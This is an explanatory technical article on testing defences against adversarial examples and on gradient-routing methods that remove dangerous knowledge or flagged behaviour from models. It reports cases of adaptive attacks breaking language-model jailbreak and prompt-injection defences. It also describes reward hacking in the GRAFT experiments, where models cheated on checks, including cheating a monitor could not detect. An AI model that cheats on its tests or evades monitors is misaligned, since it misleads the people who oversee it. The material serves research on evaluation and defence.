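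Tramèr's team changed the attack's goal to finding a small perturbation that made the classifier's logits match those of an unaltered image from another class. The classifier had ordinary confidence on the resulting images, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the team added EOT to the new goal, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images. Even a perfect optimiser would have failed with the original goal, so repairing the gradients would not have helped. None of the five warning signs needed to appear, and AutoAttack would not address the problem because it attacks only the classifier and does not try to evade a detector.

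Prior knowledge about the task can also expose a weak test. One defence for handwritten digits reportedly kept accuracy above 75% when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. The designers had shown only that the defence worked against examples made to fool an undefended classifier. When Tramèr's team attacked the classifier and the defence together, changing a median of 14.8 pixels was enough to succeed, about the same as for an undefended model.

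Standard attacks now include some of this tailoring. Against Max-Mahalanobis training, Tramèr's team first divided the logits by a constant, which reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then wrote a loss based on the distances that the defence uses to choose a label, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. The DLR loss in AutoAttack did as well without any adjustment. But the averaging that defeated k-Winners-Take-All would not have worked against the detector, nor would matching logits have smoothed the jumps in k-Winners-Take-All. Any fixed set of attacks is designed around known obstacles, and a new defence can introduce another.

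Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but results from language-model agents have begun to cast doubt on this. Talluri reports a 2025 benchmark in which one agent broke 75% of simplified defences but only 13% of those in real research code, while another broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of those in real code. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. An agent that reads a defence's code and designs an attack for it is producing an adaptive attack. If such agents become reliable, tailored testing will take less human work, but a fixed list of attacks will still not be enough.

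### Certified robustness

Proof offers a way around the search altogether. Attacks can only lower an estimate of robustness from above. A certificate starts from below, by showing mathematically that no perturbation within the limit changes the label. The share of test images with both a certificate and a correct label is the certified accuracy, and

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the worst perturbation} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

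A linear classifier with two classes shows why masking cannot inflate the lower bound. Let the gap between the correct logit and the other one be $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the smallest possible gap is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} g(x + \delta) = g(x) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The image is certified if the smallest gap is positive. In the earlier saturation example, the gap was 2 and a perturbation could lower it by 3, so the smallest gap is $-1$ and the image is not certified. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives $200 - 300 = -100$, which is still negative. The larger logits made the attacker's computed gradient vanish, but calculating the smallest gap does not use that gradient.

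Exact minimisation is usually too slow for a large network, so verifiers often calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. One method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two units both copy it, their difference is always zero. A verifier that tracks each unit separately uses only the range of each unit, so it calculates that the difference lies between $-0.2$ and 0.2. Because this range is valid but too wide, a failed certificate does not prove that an adversarial example exists, and certified accuracy may be much lower than true robustness.

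The two bounds are sometimes nearly equal. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose designers had trained it to make certification easier. At a limit of 0.3, its certified accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so about 64 of the 10,000 test images remained undecided. The designers' own attack had given an overestimate of 96.38%, but the certificate had already limited how large that error could be.

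Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established in 2019, gives a certificate for the $\ell_2$ distance. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. If that label has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other label has probability at most $p_B$, then the answer cannot change within a distance of

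$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16. In practice, the tester estimates the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with absolute certainty. Parametric Noise Injection also used noise, but its apparent robustness depended on the failure of an attack. Smoothing counts votes and does not depend on any attack failing.

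A certificate covers only the stated kind of perturbation, so a proof for small pixel changes does not guarantee robustness to rotation. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable methods could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits. Masking cannot raise a valid lower bound, but a faulty verifier can report an invalid one. Talluri notes that a benchmark called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

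### Language models

Warning signs from image classification have also raised doubts about language-model defences. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a form of training meant to interrupt a model when it starts to produce harmful content. The original evaluation reported attack success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for two models when the attacker could freely alter the numerical vectors that represent the model's input.

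Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these low rates suspicious because an attack with no limit on its changes should normally succeed every time. When they repeated the evaluation with a stronger attack, the success rate rose to 100% for both models.

The unlimited-attack check is less conclusive here than for images. An image attacker can always substitute a picture from another class, but there may be no input that makes a language model produce a given harmful answer, for example if the model never learned the necessary information. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that findings from other fields might not transfer directly. In this case the suspicion proved correct, and their attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers.

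Poor tuning is a better-supported explanation for this than gradient masking, though some masking is still possible. Schwinn and Geisler found that the original attack was very sensitive to one of its settings, which suggests it was poorly tuned. Their own attack also followed gradients, so the models' gradients must have contained useful information. But they did not measure how informative those gradients were, and circuit-breaker training may have made the loss harder to follow without making it useless. In either case, the original figures overstated robustness. Attackers can set these vectors directly only if they have the model's weights, so the result matters most for openly released models.

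*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a larger re-evaluation of 12 recent defences of many kinds. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, which hide hostile instructions in material it reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Benchmarks differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

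Nasr and colleagues blamed two common practices. Many designers test against a fixed collection of old attack texts, which shows only that the defence stops those texts. Others run a general-purpose optimiser with little computing power, without adapting it to the defence. Both practices are inadequate for image classifiers too, but a failed gradient-based attack is even less informative for language models. Text consists of discrete words, and a small change in wording can alter the output unpredictably, so Nasr and colleagues considered current gradient-based attacks on these models unreliable. A language model can therefore withstand such an attack even if it is neither robust nor masking its gradients.

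## How gradient routing confines learning to chosen parameters

Researchers have used gradient routing mainly to produce language models that lack knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as virology. The usual alternative is to filter the data by removing texts on that subject before training. Filtering works well if developers find all of those texts, but labels for billions of documents are expensive and often wrong. With filtering, a developer who wants several models with different subjects removed must also train each one separately. With gradient routing, the developer trains on all the texts and later deletes the parameters that learned the unwanted subject. The texts on that subject are called the forget data, and the rest are called the retain data.

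### A weight on every edge

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries one operation's output to the next. Cloud and colleagues give every edge a weight $\alpha$ that can differ between training examples and that multiplies the gradient flowing back along the edge. For the $i$-th example $z_i$, the routed derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the output of node $a$ is

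$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial a} = \sum_{b \in \mathrm{child}(a)} \alpha^i_{(a,b)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial b} \, \frac{\partial b(z_i)}{\partial a},$$

where the children of $a$ are the nodes that take its output as an input. The calculation starts at the loss, where the routed derivative is 1, and works backwards. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary backpropagation. The forward pass contains no $\alpha$, so routing does not change what the network predicts with its current parameters, only how those parameters change next.

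In the small network from the first section, where $h = wx$ and $p = vh$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ was 4. A weight of $\alpha$ on the edge from $h$ to $p$ changes this derivative to $4\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, training leaves $w$ unchanged, as with the stop-gradient. With $\alpha = -0.75$, the derivative becomes $-3$, so training moves $w$ in the direction that increases the loss.

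Cloud and colleagues masked the outputs of a few layers and usually gave the same weights to everything in a group, such as all labelled forget data, rather than setting a separate weight for every edge and every example.

### Splitting a digit encoder

One experiment used an autoencoder for MNIST digits. Its encoder compressed an image into 32 numbers, and its decoder reconstructed the image from them. The aim was to store digits 0 to 4 in the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 in the last 16, so for an image of a 3, the edges leaving the last 16 numbers had a weight of 0. The decoder still used all 32 numbers, but the reconstruction error could change the encoder only through the first 16.

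This does not guarantee a split, because the encoder still computes the last 16 numbers for a 3, and they may describe it well even though they were not trained on any 3s. Cloud and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the absolute size of all 32 numbers and did not route its gradient. For a 3, the penalty shrinks the last 16 numbers because no gradient from the reconstruction error counteracts it. A second penalty, which helped but was not essential, discouraged correlations between the two halves.

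To find out what the last 16 numbers contained, the team kept the encoder fixed and trained another decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from those numbers alone. The table shows this decoder's average error per pixel.

| How the encoder was trained | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
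| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| On digits 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| On digits 5–9 only, with a size penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the test decoder drew digits 5 to 9 accurately and produced nearly the same blur for digits 0 to 4. Neither routing nor the penalties achieved this alone. The reason, shown in the fifth row, is that an encoder that had never seen a 3 could still encode one, presumably because digits share strokes. Keeping data away from some parameters therefore does not ensure that they are useless for that data, a problem that also affects data filtering.

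Cloud and colleagues called the separation of digits "unnatural" and reported that it needed heavy regularisation. They obtained a similar split in a 34-layer classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs, but the classifier's accuracy fell significantly. Based on brief checks, they attributed the fall to routing and not to the regularisation penalty.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues developed a three-step procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model, using 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about 20% of the total.

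Before training, the team first expanded the model by adding 64 neurons to the MLP in each of five layers. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token (a word or part of a word) separately.

The second step trains the whole model to predict the next token while routing the forget data. The new neurons learn normally from every token. On forget stories, the weight applied to the original neurons in the five layers depends on how typical the token is of such stories. For "tree", which appears only in forget stories, the weight is $-0.75$, so the original neurons become worse at predicting it. For "the", it is about 1. The word "bird" is about four times as common in forget stories as in others, and its weight is about 0.27.

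The third step deletes the new neurons. Deletion also damages the model's general ability, so the team then trained the model on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two training steps.

Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing barely hurt its performance, so routing was responsible for the effect. However, because of the negative weight, the original neurons might still encode information about trees but have learned to avoid the word "tree", which would also raise the loss on forget stories. To check this, Cloud and colleagues compared the ablated model with one that had never been trained on forget stories. The ablated model was worse at predicting the forget tokens that they had not routed and better at predicting the routed ones, the reverse of what we would expect if it had only learned to avoid the word. They described the measurements as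 preliminary.

The filtered model also wrote more fluently than the ablated model, though it had not learned what a tree is. When prompted with a big oak tree, it produced a story in which the tree is called Bob and goes shopping for thread. The ablated model produced broken sentences because deletion had left gaps in its language. Even in a story about a girl named Lily, it had the characters find a toy "under a big, and".

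### SGTM: masking parameter gradients

A mask on a neuron's output has two side effects, which can be seen in a network with two hidden units. Let $h_1 = w_1 x$, $h_2 = w_2 x$ and $p = c_1 h_1 + c_2 h_2$, with $x = 2$, $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 1$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 0.5$. The prediction $p$ is 4. If the target is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is 2. Suppose this is a forget example and only the second unit should learn from it.

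| Derivative with respect to | No routing | Output of the first unit masked | Parameter gradients of the first unit zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_1$ | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| $w_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $c_2$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $x$ | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Masking the output stops $w_1$ from learning, but forget data still change $c_1$, which will remain after deletion. It also reduces the derivative with respect to $x$ from 4 to 1, so if $x$ comes from an earlier layer, that layer receives the wrong gradient. Shilov and colleagues identified both problems and avoided them in SGTM, published in December 2025. SGTM runs backpropagation normally and sets the unwanted parameter gradients to zero just before the update.

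SGTM reserves some MLP neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) in every layer. In a 64-million-parameter model, Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 of 2,048 neurons and one of 32 heads per layer. These are the forget parameters, and all the others are retain parameters. Training treats three groups of data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
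|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Normal | Retain parameters' gradients set to zero | Forget only |
| Unlabelled data | Normal | Normal | Both |
| Labelled retain data | Forget parameters set to zero | Normal | Retain only |

Switching off the forget parameters in the forward pass on labelled retain data prepares the model for their deletion. If they were always on, the rest of the network could come to depend on them. The labelled retain set should contain only data that a classifier labels with confidence. In an experiment on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues put 10% of the non-biology articles in this set and treated the other 90% as unlabelled.

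Their first test removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, SGTM ended with almost the same loss on Spanish as perfect filtering. A filter that missed the same 1% removed Spanish less well at every matched level of English performance. But SGTM learned English more slowly, and its final English loss was about what the imperfectly filtered model had reached after 80% of training. When the labels identified all the Spanish text, SGTM had no advantage over filtering.

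The Wikipedia experiment compared several kinds of routing for removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues' output masks slowed learning severely, and the model's final losses roughly matched those a filtered model reached after only 20% of its training. Shilov and colleagues also tried letting forget data update the weights that carry neurons' outputs onward, like $c_1$ in the example. This lowered the loss on general text, but the trade-off between keeping general knowledge and removing biology became worse than under filtering.

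### GRAM: one module per subject

SGTM gives a developer one removable part. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published GRAM, which adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. Every MLP block keeps its main network, the core, and gains several smaller ones beside it. If $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules and $h_{\text{in}}$ is the block's input, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

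where $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. In the main experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model had 800 million parameters and trained on about 16 billion tokens of general data and 40 million on each subject.

Two probabilities control the updates. One of them, called auxiliary spread ($p_{\text{as}}$), is the probability that the core learns from a batch of virology text. The core and the virology module are both on for such a batch, and the module always learns from it. A low $p_{\text{as}}$ keeps virology out of the core, while a high value improves the model but makes the removal of virology knowledge less complete.

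On a batch of general text, the core always learns. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, called core robustness, one randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns from the batch. Without this step, no module would be trained on general text, and switching one on later could disrupt the model's output on such text.

Roland and colleagues measured both effects on children's stories sorted by topic. Their score, the compute ratio, is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match the new model's loss, so a score of 1 means the new model is as good as the ordinary one. As auxiliary spread rose from 0 to 1, the score on general stories improved from 0.90 to 0.97, but the score on topics whose modules were off also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. With core robustness at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module switched on. At middle values, both scores were about 0.93. With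 core robustness at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored 0.79 without them.

The main experiment used an auxiliary spread of 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2, so the core learned from about half of the batches on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen during such batches.

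Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ configurations. A hospital laboratory could use the model with only the virology module on, while the public version had all four off. Filtering would need 16 separate runs to match this. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data, one with none of the subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM performed about as well as these models on both kept and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. It also worked with all four modules on, although it had never trained that way.

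Removal does not bring the score close to zero, even with filtering. On the children's stories, the score on removed topics was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering, because continuing a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, scores on removed subjects fell as size increased under both methods. Roland and colleagues suggested that specialised knowledge makes up more of what a larger model learns about a subject.

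With complete labels, GRAM scored about the same in the main experiment as a simpler method that trains a core model on general data and then fits a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better when many labels were missing. It also did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because the adapters interfered with one another.

### GRAFT: routing flagged behaviour

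Researchers can also apply routing to behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts, or episodes, that earned the most reward. If a shortcut earns as much as doing the task as intended, the model may learn to cheat, which is called reward hacking. A monitor can flag only some of this cheating.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presented GRAFT for this problem. GRAFT freezes a finished language model and adds two equally sized sets of new neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter.

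| Episode | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged as cheating | Both | Forget only, with its gradient doubled |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Retain only |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The anchor task trains the model to work without it, as SGTM does by switching off the forget parameters on retain data. The main anchor task was a set of programming problems on which cheating was impossible.

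The monitor decides which adapter learns but does not change the reward. Blocking one of two equal adapters removes about half of the gradient, so without doubling the remaining gradient, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly, as if the monitor had reduced its reward. Adam, the standard training algorithm, would undo this doubling because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Ward and colleagues therefore calculated that size from the gradient before routing.

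They tested GRAFT on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model submits its answer and the code that checks it. With both adapters on, the trained model cheated in up to 38% of episodes. After they deleted one adapter, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the puzzle that did not allow cheating, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they trained both adapters on every episode and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. When they subtracted reward for flagged episodes, it cheated about 26% of the time, always in ways the monitor could not detect.

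The forget adapter seems to have learned a fairly general tendency to cheat. On a different set of programming problems, the model cheated 39.6% of the time with the adapter on and 9.9% with it deleted, compared with 11.5% for the original model. But in four of five variants with less familiar instructions, the adapter hardly affected cheating, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter had also learned some useful skills.

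Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to ordinary training on recorded examples, using Qwen3-32B and programming sessions, half of which contained cheating. Labels covered only a fifth of the cheating. When the researchers told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without the instruction, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment used one training run per method, so small differences mean little.

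GRAFT does not always beat simpler methods. In a version of the puzzle where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, it did no better than inoculation prompting, which trains the model with instructions to cheat and removes them afterwards. GRAFT also fails when the model cheats in every episode, because there are no honest attempts to reinforce.

### Absorption

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering is that it can also affect unlabelled forget data. This depends on absorption, the tendency of such data to be learned in the parameters that already hold the labelled forget data. Cloud and colleagues suggested that labelled examples first create features in the chosen parameters, and that these features then help to predict similar unlabelled examples, leaving less error for the other parameters to learn from.

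The loss function shows how large this effect could be. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $-(1 - p)$. Suppose the retain parameters alone would give the correct token in a virology text a probability of 0.1, but the forget parameters raise it to 0.9. The derivative shrinks in size from 0.9 to 0.1, so the retain parameters receive a signal one-ninth as strong, even though nobody labelled the text or masked its gradient.

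On this account, absorption requires the forget parameters to be on when the model processes unlabelled text. The story experiment's comparison with another method, DEMix, fits this. DEMix also trained a separate block on labelled forget stories, but switched it off for everything else. Whenever some labels were missing, deleting that block made the model better at forget stories, not worse. Expand, Route, Ablate still removed more than filtering did.

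Absorption may also extend to related subjects. Cloud and colleagues routed only one token, "California", to one of the numbers that a 303-million-parameter model passes between its layers. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became some of the tokens most closely associated with that number.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled forget data escapes absorption. They trained ordinary models on English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded the loss on Spanish for each amount. They could then convert an SGTM model's loss after ablation into an equivalent number of Spanish tokens. Leakage is

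$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}.$$

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled, and the final model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage is the ratio of these two numbers, about 0.007 here, while filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 for the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, and was higher for smaller models.

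These leakage values may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises its loss even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by adjusting the output probabilities after training, but not when measuring leakage. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology. The low values are good evidence that most of the unlabelled Spanish was absorbed, but they can't reliably predict leakage for a dangerous subject in a large model.

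Gradient sizes provide more direct but weaker evidence. Shilov and colleagues took a trained SGTM model, turned off all masking, and measured the gradient for each test story relative to the size of the parameters. The forget parameters received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English. The retain parameters received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish, which is surprising if they learn almost nothing from unlabelled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggested that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size. The model had also been trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows that knowledge was localised by the end of training, not that absorption occurs when labels are missing.

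Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with missing labels on more realistic subjects. They removed half of the labels and, for unlabelled text, kept the core and every module on and learning. After they switched off all four modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and for the LoRA method, both of which treated unlabelled text as general. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two 0.99. General damage is unlikely to explain the large gap on sensitive subjects, so this is strong evidence that routing helps when labels are incomplete. It does not prove that absorption is the reason, and Roland and colleagues said they had not investigated the mechanism directly. They ran the test on a 400-million-parameter model and had to shrink the modules from about 10% of the original MLP's size to 1.25% to get good results.

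Ward and colleagues found less support for the original account. In exploratory experiments with small reinforcement-learning tasks, gradient sizes did not differ clearly between the two adapters, although they had in SGTM. They also distinguished two effects that the original account combines. The forget adapter may already make undetected cheating likely, so that these episodes cause smaller updates everywhere, or it may take a larger share of each update. Comparing gradient sizes between adapters tests only the second effect, for which they reserved the word "absorption", so their result does not rule out the first.

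Reinforcement learning also allows a third explanation. A model that already earns a high reward from detected cheating gains little from other kinds and may rarely try them. This happened in the arithmetic puzzle, where undetectable cheating never became common. GRAFT's success there is therefore poor evidence for absorption in either sense.

### The costs of routing

Shilov and colleagues measured how much SGTM weakened a model as a compute penalty, the share of an ordinary model's training that could be skipped while still reaching the same loss. The aim is a high penalty on biology. The table compares SGTM with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

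| Subject of the test articles | SGTM | Biology filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The penalty on general knowledge is 5% in the main results, 6% in the introduction and both in the appendix, but this discrepancy matters little. Both filtered models were trained on more general articles, using the compute saved by leaving out biology. They therefore did better than the ordinary model, so SGTM trailed them by more than it trailed the ordinary model.

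SGTM has another drawback for a developer who also wants to offer the model with its biology knowledge intact. Before deletion, the standard SGTM model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%, which is lower than with either filter. GRAM's four modules together add about 40% to the size of the MLP blocks, so they need extra memory.

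Deleting neurons can itself damage a model considerably. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to chosen neurons in a 700-million-parameter model, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they had to train the model further before they could judge whether the deletion had selectively removed what it learned about virology.

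Results also depend heavily on settings, including which data to route, how many parameters to reserve and how strongly to mask, and can depend on routine programming choices. Large training runs usually add up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the first version of GRAM, this mixed general-text gradients into the updates of the specialised modules. When Roland and colleagues kept the gradients separate in a 200-million-parameter model, the score on subjects whose modules were on rose from 0.75 to 1.11, with almost no change on removed subjects. Most of their larger experiments used the earlier version. Without anchor tasks, GRAFT's performance fell to almost nothing in two of six small test environments, although it hardly changed in the arithmetic puzzle.

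If a useful skill and a dangerous one depend on the same knowledge, neither better settings nor a different choice of parameters will separate them completely. Much of what a person needs to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine and neighbouring subjects shows how far the effects of removal can spread. Filtering has the same difficulty, though routing may offer a better compromise.

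The largest language model trained from scratch with routing has 5 billion parameters, and researchers do not know how later training stages, such as instruction tuning, would affect the separation. Roland and colleagues expect that adding GRAM to a production system would take significant effort. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. The papers on the other three methods report no production use either.

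## What separates gradient routing from gradient masking

An attacker can get around gradient masking without changing any of the model's weights, but undoing gradient routing after the chosen part of the model has been deleted requires training the model again. Most of the other differences between the two follow from this one.

| | Gradient masking | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient affected | Input gradient | Parameter gradients |
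| When it has its effect | When someone attacks the finished model | During training |
| Intent | Often accidental, sometimes deliberate | Always deliberate |
| What remains in the finished model | The adversarial examples | Weights that hold a subject mainly in one removable part |
| Claim made for the model | Small input changes rarely cause errors | Deleting that part removes the subject |

Defensive distillation leaves a network's weakness in place. When Carlini and Wagner divided the distilled network's logits by a constant, the attack that distillation had blocked worked again on the same weights. With gradient routing, if virology texts updated only one module and the developer has deleted it, correcting a gradient calculation will not bring back what the module contained. Until the module is deleted, the knowledge is still in the model and anyone can use it.

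Intent is a less reliable way to tell the two apart, because some designers mask gradients on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, argued that the sudden jumps in a k-Winners-Take-All network would largely stop gradient-based searches for adversarial examples without disturbing training. A network's parameter gradients can therefore be good enough to train it while its input gradients are nearly useless to an attacker.

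*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined this defence because its success would have contradicted the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. Xiao and colleagues also claimed an advantage against black-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) pointed out that, if this were true, theirs would be the first defence in which gradient masking helped against both white-box and black-box attacks. The gradient-free Square Attack later succeeded against such a network, which counts against the claim.

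A stronger attack can refute a claim that a model is robust. A claim that knowledge was removed is false if the remaining weights still hold it, which researchers check with relearning tests.

### The stop-gradient in the routing code

Although routing is meant to affect only training, one way of programming it can also spoil the input gradient. Cloud and colleagues published a short PyTorch example that routes gradients at the output of each layer. Its central line is:

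```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output, `mask` contains the routing weights for the current data, and `detach()` is PyTorch's stop-gradient. Write $a$ for the output, $m$ for the mask and $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient. Since $\mathrm{sg}(a)$ has the same value as $a$, the forward pass gives

$$m\,a + (1 - m)\,\mathrm{sg}(a) = m\,a + (1 - m)\,a = a,$$

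whatever the mask is. On the backward pass, PyTorch treats $\mathrm{sg}(a)$ as a constant, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is

$$m \cdot 1 + (1 - m) \cdot 0 = m.$$

The true derivative is 1, but backpropagation multiplies every derivative that passes back through this line by $m$. This is intended for the derivatives for the weights of earlier layers, but it also applies to the derivative for the input.

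The program that runs the network takes the masks as an argument along with the data. A tester who reused the training code for an attack without removing the masks would get the wrong input gradient. In the small network from the first section, with $h = wx$ and $p = vh$, the input gradient was 6. A mask of $m$ on $h$ changes it to $6m$. The table uses mask values from the experiment on children's stories, where the weight was about 0.27 for "bird" and $-0.75$ for "tree".

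| Mask | Computed input gradient | Effect on an attack that uses only the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | None, because the gradient is exact |
| 0.27 | 1.62 | None, because the sign is still right |
| 0 | 0 | The attack does not move |
| −0.75 | −4.5 | The attack moves the wrong way |

With a mask of 0 or $-0.75$, the routed model would show gradient masking by accident, since raising the input still raises the loss.

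A mask that blocks only some of a layer's units can also reverse the input gradient. Let $h_1 = 3x$, $h_2 = x$ and $p = 0.5h_1 - 0.5h_2$, so that $p = x$. With $x = 2$ and a target of 1, the squared error is 1 and the true input gradient is 2. A zero mask on the gradient through $h_1$ removes its contribution of 3 and leaves $-1$. An attacker using this gradient to raise the loss would lower $x$, which would reduce the loss. In a language model, residual connections also carry information around each layer, so a zero mask on one layer's MLP would usually distort the input gradient without making it zero.

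If every mask is set to 1, the line returns `act` with a derivative of 1, and the input gradient is exact. An attacker with the code can also delete the line, since it never affects the model's output. This is easier than BPDA, in which the attacker has to invent a substitute for a derivative that is useless or missing. A tester can detect a leftover mask by changing the input slightly and checking whether the change in loss matches the computed gradient.

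### Zeroing gradients after backpropagation

SGTM, the version of routing that Shilov and colleagues developed, cannot cause this error, because it zeroes parameter gradients only after backpropagation has finished. If $M$ is an array of zeros and ones, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \big(M \odot \nabla_\theta L\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The input gradient does not appear in this formula. It also does not depend on any of the entries that $M$ sets to zero, because a weight's derivative is an end point of the backward calculation. For $h = wx$, the program multiplies the derivative for $h$ by $x$ to get the derivative for $w$, and by $w$ to get the derivative for $x$. Discarding the first product does not affect the second. Even if a tester left SGTM's masks on during an attack, nothing would happen, since an attack does not update the weights.

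SGTM's only change to the forward pass is to switch off the forget parameters on labelled retain data. This changes the model's output, but backpropagation still gives the exact input gradient of the changed model. The same is true when a developer switches off GRAM's modules or GRAFT's adapters. A tester only has to attack the same configuration that they score. Searching for adversarial examples with a module on and then testing them with it off would be a transfer attack between two related models, which could easily be weaker than a direct attack.

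Where the mask acts would matter if routing were combined with adversarial training, because PGD needs correct input gradients. With Cloud and colleagues' masks, PGD would use distorted gradients on the forget data and might produce weak adversarial examples. The model would then be training against a poor attack, which is how one-step adversarial training goes wrong. A trainer could avoid this by setting the masks to 1 while PGD runs and restoring them for the weight update, a precaution that SGTM would not need.

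### Whether routing protects against adversarial inputs

All of this is inferred from how the algorithms work. No published study appears to have attacked a gradient-routed model with adversarial examples, so nobody knows whether routing makes models more or less robust to them.

There is little reason to expect gradient routing to improve adversarial robustness. Unlike adversarial training, it involves no search for harmful perturbations. It uses the ordinary loss on unaltered data and changes only which weights are updated. The trained model is an ordinary network, whether or not part of it is later deleted, so Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples applies to it as much as to any other.

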